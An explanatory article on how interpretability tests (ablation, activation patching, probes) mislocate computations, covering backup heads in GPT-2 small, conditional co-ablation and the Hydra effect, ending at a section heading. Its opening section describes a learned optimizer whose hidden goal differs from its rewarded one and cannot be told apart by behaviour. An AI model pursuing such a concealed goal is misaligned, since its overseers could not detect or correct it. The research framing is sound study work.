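# Redundancy, the Hydra effect and probe artifacts: how tests that locate planning and goals in neural networks go wrong

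## What it means to locate a computation, and the three tests used

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set during training. Engineers choose the task and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps by studying the network's internal states. Much of their work consists of claims that a named part of a network carries out a particular computation or stores what that computation needs. These are called localization claims, and some of the boldest are about which part of a network holds its plan or its goal.

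*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a safety reason to look for goals inside a network. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective stored inside the system. Because training selects only on outputs, a network that becomes an optimizer may have a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose stored goal is "reach something red" earns the same reward as one whose goal is to reach a door, so trials in these mazes cannot distinguish them. The two agents behave differently only when the doors are blue and red objects lie elsewhere. Someone who could find and read the stored goal could tell which goal the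 agent had before the doors changed colour.

Behaviour also cannot show whether a system is an optimizer because a system can reliably produce a result without searching for anything, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as producing several candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network can therefore have a plan without searching. The paper counts a plan as causally represented if a simple model can extract it from the network's current state and if changing that state changes the plan to match. These two conditions require different tests.

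Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers may be unable to steer a behaviour reliably even after an intervention has confirmed the mechanism behind it.

### The parts of a network

Language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. That list is the residual stream. The network then passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately, and its individual units are neurons. Both add their output to what is already there:

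state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The final state is the starting state plus everything the heads and MLPs have added, so it makes sense to ask how much one of them contributed. A last matrix multiplication turns the final state into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

Networks that play grid games are often convolutional. Their internal state is a stack of grids, called channels, each with one number per location on the board or image. In either kind of network, a researcher can also single out a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers in a state. Here, "component" means any head, layer, channel, neuron, direction or other part that someone can change separately from the rest.

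### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and seeing what the network can no longer do. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on an unrelated input.

The choice of replacement value for a neuron can reverse a test's result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten two-option questions about capital cities and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to new ones, so by the usual standards the selected neurons seemed to help the model recall capitals. But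 when Yavuz replaced their values with those the same neurons take on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their values were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 from question to question. Zeroing them had removed a fixed quantity on which the answer depends, and there was no sign that it had also removed information about any particular capital.

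Replacing activations with their means can also put a network in a state it never reaches. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, cites an example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a state the pair never takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that researchers variously use zeros, means and resampled values, and describes the argument that zeros and means both push a network too far from states it could reach. Each resampled value has occurred on some input, though perhaps never together with the other values around it.

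### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a state with one the researcher has deliberately chosen. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites that layer's output with the saved one. The researcher checks whether the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the process for each remaining layer.

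The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Comparing the Louvre prompt with the Colosseum prompt traces the landmark. Comparing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would trace the language of the sentence, because the landmark stays the same. The experiment misses components that work the same way on both prompts. For example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the person but miss those that make the answer a country.

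Patching has two directions, noising and denoising. Both use a clean run, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, in which an altered input removes it. Noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean state was necessary. Resample ablation is noising with a less carefully chosen source. Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns, which tests whether that state is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, yet many experiments run only one. Work on factual recall in GPT models showed that the result can also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output.

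### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict a label from a network's internal state. The researcher records the states at one place in the network on many inputs, labels each state (with the direction of the agent's next move, for example), and trains the classifier on them without changing the network. If the classifier does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the label is decodable from that place.

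A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which brain-imaging software found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The equivalent test for a neural network is to reset its weights to random values and run the same analysis. The experimenters did this 100 times for BERT, an older language model, and trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The most likely reason is that words such as "awful" are already in the input, and random layers scramble them without erasing them.

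The trained network did better in a second experiment, in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160m. Probes given only the input embeddings, before any layer had acted, explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Layers with random weights lowered that to about 38% by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the gap was well outside what chance would produce. So training helped, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A probe artifact is a result that reflects the probe, its labels or its data rather than what the network represents and uses.

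### Direct and total effect

In both ablation and patching, changing one component changes the input to everything after it, so later components may also behave differently. "The effect of the component" can therefore mean two things, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes using definitions from causal inference. Let u be the input, Y the output of interest (usually one logit), Z the component, and z′ the value that replaces its normal one. Let M be all the other components and m(u) the values they take in the undisturbed run. The expression do(...) means "force these variables to these values".

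Total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

Direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Ordinary ablation measures the total effect of changing a component, which includes any changes this causes in the rest of the network. The direct effect includes only what the component itself sends to the output, with everything else held fixed. In a transformer, the direct effect on a logit is easy to approximate because the final state is a sum that includes the component's own output. One can multiply that output by the last matrix while keeping the network's rescaling step fixed.

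A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows that the total and direct effects of removing a component can differ. Component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f, where f is a later component that gives 0 when x equals u and gives u otherwise. If u = 1, then in the intact network x = 1, f = 0 and y = 1, so x supplies the whole output. Setting x to 0 makes f switch to 1, so y is still 1 and the total effect is zero. If f is held at 0 when x is set to 0, y falls to 0, so the direct effect is −1. An experimenter who only ablated x would wrongly conclude that it didn't contribute to the output. This is an example of self-repair, a change in later components that restores some or all of the lost output. Here f is a backup component, which matters little until another component is removed. Trained networks, including GPT-2 small, also contain backup components.

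A component's direct effect can also be small when its total effect is large. An early component may send almost nothing straight to the output but supply information that every later component depends on.

### One example in both directions

Redundancy can hide a component's effect even when no other component reacts to the damage. For example, a network might compute y = max(a, b), with a = b = 1 in the clean run and a = b = 0 in the corrupted run. The output is then 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising a alone, which means replacing its clean value with its corrupted one, leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, and so does noising b alone. Noising both lowers the output to 0. Each input therefore has a measured effect of 0% on its own, although the two together have an effect of 100%.

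If the function is instead y = min(a, b), noising a gives min(0, 1) = 0, a loss of 100%, and noising b also gives a loss of 100%. These losses can't be shares of responsibility, because they add up to 200%.

Denoising starts from the corrupted run, where both inputs are 0. Under max, restoring a alone gives max(1, 0) = 1, a full recovery, and so does restoring b alone. Under min, restoring either one alone gives min(1, 0) = 0, no recovery. Noising gives the opposite results, with an effect under min but not under max. The table shows the percentage of the output that noising removes or denoising restores, and includes the average of a and b for comparison.

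| Function | Noise a | Noise b | Noise both | Denoise a | Denoise b | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| min(a, b) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| (a + b)/2 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The reversal happens because, for values between 0 and 1, min(a, b) = 1 − max(1 − a, 1 − b), so swapping clean for corrupted turns one function into the other. The two directions agree and the shares sum to 100% only when the inputs add up. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates, where noising finds all the inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite.

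Philosophers call the max case overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks strike together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the simple counterfactual test neither throw caused it to break. Mueller argues that testing one component at a time will systematically miss such causes, and recommends intervening in both directions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs an explicit example in which patching any single component is sufficient, but ablating any single component changes too little for that component to count as necessary.

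It is less clear how often trained networks behave like max. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect will often add up. Yavuz's second experiment offers some evidence from two-step questions, such as a Lion King riddle whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), which in most cases changed the answer to the intermediate one. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. Among the questions whose answer changed when all 12 neurons were overwritten, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

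This redundancy is real but mild. The neurons' effects were close to additive, with a subset's effect on average somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Separate subsets that worked were also more common where the model had initially been unsure. They appeared in 13 of 15 cases with a small margin and 4 of 13 with a larger one, although Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data. When a small effect is enough to change an answer, either half of a group may be able to produce it.

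Exhaustive testing does not scale. Each extra component doubles the number of subsets, and a hundred attention heads already have more than 10^30.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The network represents its goal in layer 10" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable there | A probe, compared with probes on randomized networks | Whether any later component depends on it |
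| The network uses the information there | Changing that information, by patching or resampling, and checking that the output follows | Whether other places carry it as well |
| The place is necessary | Ablation or noising | Whether the place does the work or only feeds it |
| The place is sufficient | Denoising | Whether the work happened there or earlier, and whether another place would do as well |

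The wording of papers often blurs the differences between these three tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the usual meaning of their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", with what the experiments could establish. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. This figure measures ambiguous wording rather than false findings, and it depends on the annotators' own scale of verbs.

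The max network uses both a and b to compute its output, but neither is necessary. If we add a third number c that copies a but has no outgoing connections, a probe will read the value of a from c perfectly. Noising either a or c alone leaves the output unchanged, so noising cannot distinguish the working part from the idle copy. Denoising can, because restoring a brings the output back and restoring c does not. Finding no effect with noising or denoising alone is therefore weak evidence that a component is idle.

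A positive effect is better evidence of use, but it rests on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists those behind activation patching: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit, and that the output measure captures the property in question. Papers seldom state these assumptions. Zero ablation can also mislead, as it made Yavuz's capital-city neurons look necessary for an answer whose content they did not carry.

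Sufficiency is the easiest of the four to overinterpret. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an imaginary network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the head's output. Denoising can therefore locate a point that carries a result computed earlier in the network. In the extreme case, copying the whole final state of a clean run restores any behaviour without showing where it was computed.

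A sufficient description is also not necessarily the only one. Suppose a network computes "A or B", and both are true. A description of the network that contains only A reproduces the output, and so does one that contains only B. Neither can be made smaller, so looking for the smallest description does not settle which to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a similar case to argue that the test should include interventions on single components. The description with only A implies that removing A will switch the output off, but in the actual network B keeps it on.

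## Backup heads in GPT-2 small: parts that matter only after others are removed

The first known case of self-repair in a language model came from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model predicts the next word after text like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main competitor is "John", the subject. They measured performance by subtracting the subject's logit from the indirect object's. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

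### The indirect-object circuit

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do something similar. A circuit is a set of components that carries out a task, along with the connections between them.

An attention head gives a weight to each position it can read and copies information from those positions in proportion to their weights. It attends to a word when that word's position gets a large weight. In this circuit, some heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" or the word just after it, and pass on that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred. Four more heads copy that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the last heads in the chain attend less to "John".

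Those last heads are the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero). They attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the state at a name's position and calculated what each head would write if it attended only there. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

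They found the name movers with path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only along routes that avoid other attention heads. Because the change doesn't affect later heads, this comes close to measuring the head's direct effect.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they limit the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 has a more general role: when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love" and so makes "war" more likely.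 When the researchers deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. On the name task, the same behaviour lowers the logit of the right answer, because that answer is also a word the model copies from earlier in the sentence.

### Removing the name movers

Most types of head in the circuit included several heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating the three they had found, all at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the margin fell by only 5%.

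They then repeated the path patching on the damaged network. Several heads that had contributed little before now did the most to raise the logit of the right name. Wang and colleagues kept eight of these and called them backup name movers. They described the selection as arbitrary, since they simply took heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. In the intact network, four of the eight behave like weak name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John".

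The negative name movers' effects also became less negative after the ablation, and that of head 10.7 turned positive. McDougall and colleagues explain that once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", head 10.7 has no prediction to suppress, so it attends less to "Mary" and stops lowering that name's logit. They added up the changes in every later head's contribution to the margin and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. That share of the repair comes from reduced suppression and doesn't require backup name movers.

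Most of the rest came from heads that respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the copying stops. The signal they respond to is only partly clear. When McDougall and colleagues removed just the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most of the backup heads hardly changed, so something else in that output must control them.

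Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't fully explain self-repair, since McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model was later called the "Hydra effect".

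### The damage doesn't add up

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the name movers and the eight backups compensate for each other's removal. The margin on their sentences was 2.57 before any ablation. The table compares the loss from removing a whole group at once with the sum of the losses from removing its members one at a time.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
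|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group reduces the model's margin by about a tenth. Removing both reduces it by half, which is 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was about equal to the sum. This resembles the max function, except that the remaining group only partly compensates for the one removed. With all eleven heads gone, a margin of 1.27 in favour of the right name remains, so other parts of the network must also contribute to it.

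Redundancy of this kind can mislead someone who tests a circuit by running it alone. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit and got a margin within 0.46 of the full model's. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so it reproduces normal behaviour better even though it leaves out those heads.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike even after the same heads are removed from both. A circuit that contains only half of an "A or B" computation passes the ordinary test but fails this one. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the circuit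 was still incomplete even with the eight backup heads.

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to remove all the name movers together. Gong and colleagues turned that step into a general procedure called conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The analyst starts with a set S of components already known to matter, here the three name movers, and treats every other head as a candidate.

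1. Run the intact network and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S and record the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record how the logits change from those in step 3.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

For a candidate u, the score is

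score(u) = E(change from removing u, with S gone) − E(change from removing u, with S present)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the average over prompts of the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its variance is zero, as it should be. A head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. A high score means the head's effect grew when S was removed.

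GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads, and scoring them all takes 284 passes over the prompts, or about six seconds on one graphics processor. The procedure doesn't require the right answer as an input, because E covers the whole vocabulary. But a head can also score highly because it began to push the output in an unhelpful direction.

### Why the intact network may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about this procedure. Proposition 1 says that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until S is removed. Their proof uses a small model, which in simplified form has the output

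y = q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 while S is present and 0 once it is removed. The backup's activation, b, is 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but has no connection to the output.

In the intact network q = 1, so y = 1 whatever b is. Ablating b or n therefore changes nothing. Gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change, don't distinguish them either, because b is multiplied by 1 − q, which is zero. Since b and n have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, any score calculated from these alone is the same for both. Removing S makes y = b. Ablating b then changes the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

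The proposition shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that it is common. The real backup heads also have some effect before other heads are removed, since the intact network loses 0.30 of the margin when all eight are removed.

Proposition 2 says what the change in a component's effect consists of. Take one primary component p and one backup b, and suppose the output is 10 with both present, 9 without p, 10 without b and 2 without either. Let D be the drop caused by a removal, so that D(p) = 1, D(b) = 0 and D(p, b) = 8. The interaction between the two is the part of the joint drop that the separate drops leave unexplained:

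I(p, b) = D(p, b) − D(p) − D(b) = 8 − 1 − 0 = 7

Once p is gone, removing b lowers the output from 9 to 2. This drop of 7 is b's original effect of 0 plus the interaction of 7.

With two primaries, p₁ and p₂, three interactions contribute:

change in b's effect = I(b, p₁) + I(b, p₂) + I(b, p₁, p₂)

The last term matters when a backup takes over only after both primaries have failed. Suppose the output is 1 if any of the three components is present and 0 if all are gone. Removing any two has no effect, so all the pairwise interactions are zero and testing pairs would miss the backup, b. Removing all three reveals the three-way interaction, which is 1.

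Proposition 2 extends this to a set S of any size. The change in a component's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset of S. CoAx measures that sum without computing each term, which matters because the number of terms doubles with each component added to S. But positive and negative terms can cancel, so a low score does not prove that a component is independent of S.

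### How well the method finds the backups

To test CoAx, Gong and colleagues gave it the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups among the 141 candidates. They report the result as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| State of the network when measured | Score | ROC-AUC |
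|---|---|---|
| Intact | Effect of ablating the head | 0.603 |
| Intact | Best gradient estimate of that effect | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed | Effect of ablating the head | 0.758 |
| Name movers removed | Gradient estimate | 0.767 |
| Both, one subtracted from the other | CoAx | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction. The best gradient method reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues applied the same before-and-after comparison to it, and replacing E with an ordinary squared distance still gave 0.905. Measuring only after the removal works less well because it doesn't separate heads that have become important from those that were already important.

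With only 8 backups among 141 candidates, an ROC-AUC of 0.941 means that about eight other heads rank above the average backup. An earlier version of the paper, with a slightly lower ROC-AUC of 0.909, lists its ten highest-ranked heads, and only four of them are documented backups. The others include head 1.10, an early head that barely attends to the right name and whose output doesn't grow when the name movers are removed. The top-ranked head, 11.2, is a documented backup, but it attends more to "John" in the intact network, and ablating it after the name movers were removed slightly improved the margin. So a head can have a high score and be on the documented list without helping to restore the answer.

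The backups are specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues tested whether any sufficiently damaging ablation would bring out the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. Using these sets as S gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, no better than guessing.

The researchers also ablated the name movers while holding the heads CoAx had selected at their normal outputs, so that the selected heads could not react. The margin fell sharply. In the earlier version, freezing the backups removed about 55% of the repair, and freezing random heads removed none. This is the best evidence that the change in the backup heads causes the repair rather than merely accompanying it.

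### The starting set and the labels

CoAx needs a good starting set, but the set can be incomplete. A single name mover was enough for a ROC-AUC of 0.94. With the matched wrong sets, CoAx failed but still returned a ranking. Analysts can detect this failure on GPT-2 small by checking the ranking against the documented list, but they have no such list for a behaviour nobody has studied.

The labels are not independent of CoAx. Wang and colleagues identified the backups with a similar procedure, removing the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect had grown. A score that follows their procedure more closely, by measuring the change in each head's direct contribution to the margin, reaches 0.971. Some of CoAx's success must therefore reflect the similarity between the two procedures. To address this, Gong and colleagues also built a reference set using only signals from the intact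 network.

Such a set is possible only because the backups can be detected before the removal. In the earlier version of the paper, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name in the intact network identified the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. Ranking them by how closely their output strength correlates with that of the name movers gave 0.93. These results are consistent with Proposition 1, which covers only a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect, but they narrow its practical meaning. The usual importance scores miss these heads, but checking what the heads attend to can find them. The correlation method has a weakness, which is that its top eight included both negative name movers. These are active at the same time as the name movers but do the opposite job.

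Gong and colleagues also asked whether the heads CoAx finds fill the gap in the circuit. They compared how the circuit and the full network respond to losing the name movers, and called the difference incompleteness. It was 0.47 without backups, 0.24 with the top eight heads from CoAx, and 0.50 with eight random heads. CoAx also did better than the documented backups it was tested against, which gave 0.30. Ranking heads by the ablation effect measured only after the removal gave the lowest figure, 0.18, even though it ranks the documented backups much less accurately, so low incompleteness evidently doesn't require finding the right heads.

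A test in the other direction was less favourable to CoAx. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers plus eight heads chosen by CoAx, and compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the name movers plus the documented backups. The two margins differed by 0.99 on average. With eight random heads instead, they differed by 1.24, not much worse.

### Other mechanisms and other models

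GPT-2 small's name task is the only case with a documented list of backup heads, so tests elsewhere need another standard. One option is to measure how much of the repair disappears when a given head is frozen. Gong and colleagues did this for four groups of heads, each with three kinds of prompt, and compared the results with the CoAx scores. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, which is enough to show a real connection but too weak to predict which head will do the repairing.

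They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on induction, a task in which a model continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads plus ten more chosen by CoAx, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right token. In every model the drop was larger than with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. Without Qwen2.5-7B, which had a factor of 22, the average is about 3.6.

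On this task CoAx had no clear advantage over scores from the intact network. The best gradient method averaged 6.9, and adding each model's next-strongest induction heads did better than CoAx in three of the eight models. The likely reason, given in the earlier version of the paper, is that induction heads mostly work at the same time and share the job. Heads that are already active can be detected in the intact network, so a before-and-after comparison adds less.

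## The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B, and the dispute over what self-repair is

The backup heads in GPT-2 small compensate for missing name movers on one kind of sentence. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a model more than fifty times as large. They had set out to automate ablation studies and noticed that the rest of the network changed as they removed parts of it. Later researchers found the same effect in many language models, but they disagree about what causes it and whether "repair" is the right word.

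### Removing each layer in turn

The model, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, has 7 billion weights and 32 layers, each with an attention layer (all its heads together) and an MLP layer. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first for each prompt.

They measured the direct and total effects of every attention and MLP layer. For the total effect, they used resample ablation with replacement values from 15 other prompts, and averaged the results because single replacements gave noisy ones.

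For most prompts and layers, the total effect was the smaller of the two measures. One would expect it to be larger, since removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

To find what made up the difference, the researchers recorded every layer's direct effect, ablated one layer, and recorded the effects again. In their main example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. They note in a footnote that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one new head grows and the output still falls on average.

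The MLP layers reacted differently. In the intact network, several late ones lower the logit of the top token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

### Repair and erasure can look identical

The toy model of self-repair had the output y = x + f, where f switches on when x is missing. McGrath and colleagues pair it with a second model in which f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is present. Removing x has a total effect of zero in both models, but only the first has a nonzero output to preserve.

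Real layers do both things only partly. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later component N's contribution to that logit changes by 0.7 when P is removed. The table shows two networks that fit this description.

| | N erases | N is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| P in the intact network | 1 | 1 |
| N in the intact network | −0.7 | 0 |
| Output of the intact network | 0.3 | 1 |
| N after P is removed | 0 | 0.7 |
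| Output after P is removed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Direct effect of removing P | −1 | −1 |
| Total effect of removing P | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The direct effect, the total effect and the change in N are the same in both columns, so an experimenter has to look at what N contributes before the ablation to tell the two networks apart. With erasure, the small total effect accurately measures what P adds to the output on balance, but with a backup, P supplies the whole output and the total effect leaves out most of its contribution.

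### How much of the output comes back

McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in all the later layers and call the sum the compensatory effect:

compensatory effect of ablating layer m = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

They calculated the compensatory effect for every layer and every prompt. Ablating an early layer has a large total effect, but early layers send almost nothing straight to the output, so there is little direct effect to replace. In the middle layers, the direct and compensatory effects rise and fall together, and compensation restores about 70% of the lost logit. The relation is tightest at layer 23, where a straight line explains 92% of the variance. The slope is below one at every layer past 13, so the repair is incomplete.

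The source of the compensation also changes with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in later attention layers contribute more. By layer 22 the MLP layers predict the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of it comes from MLP layers that erase less. The 92% therefore mostly measures reduced erasure. It is little evidence that attention layers take over from one another, which is what the name Hydra effect describes.

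The Chinchilla model, like the Pythia models with copy suppression, was trained without any dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for self-repair. Nobody ablates layers in ordinary use, so it's unclear why the model would use weights to protect against ablation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, a kind of "natural dropout", so a network that tolerates the loss of a layer would train better. They call this a conjecture and did not test it.

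### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are large things to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. As input they used ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it for the smaller models. They defined the repair on each token as

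self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Most heads matter on few tokens, so for each head Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed repair. It was partial on average but varied widely, even for a single head. On one token it could be close to zero, and on another it could exceed the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads with substantial direct effects showed no clear relation between direct effect and the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule, but they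 identified two factors that contribute to it.

One is the rescaling step just before the last matrix, which divides the whole state by a factor S proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains is divided by less. If no later component reacts, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

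Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss of the head's contribution. In one Pythia-160M head, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a head in the last attention layer could even raise the correct logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

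Rushing and Nanda put the average contribution of rescaling at around 30% of the head's direct effect, not of the repair. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because uncapped values were too extreme to average. They note that the figure could partly mean that rescaling outweighs the head entirely on 30% of tokens.

The other contributor is a small set of erasing neurons, which typically lower the correct logit in the intact model and lower it less once a head is ablated. One test ablated a late head in Llama-7B and measured the response of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, the single most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Different neurons do the repair on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens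 examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out.

### A third source, inside the attention head

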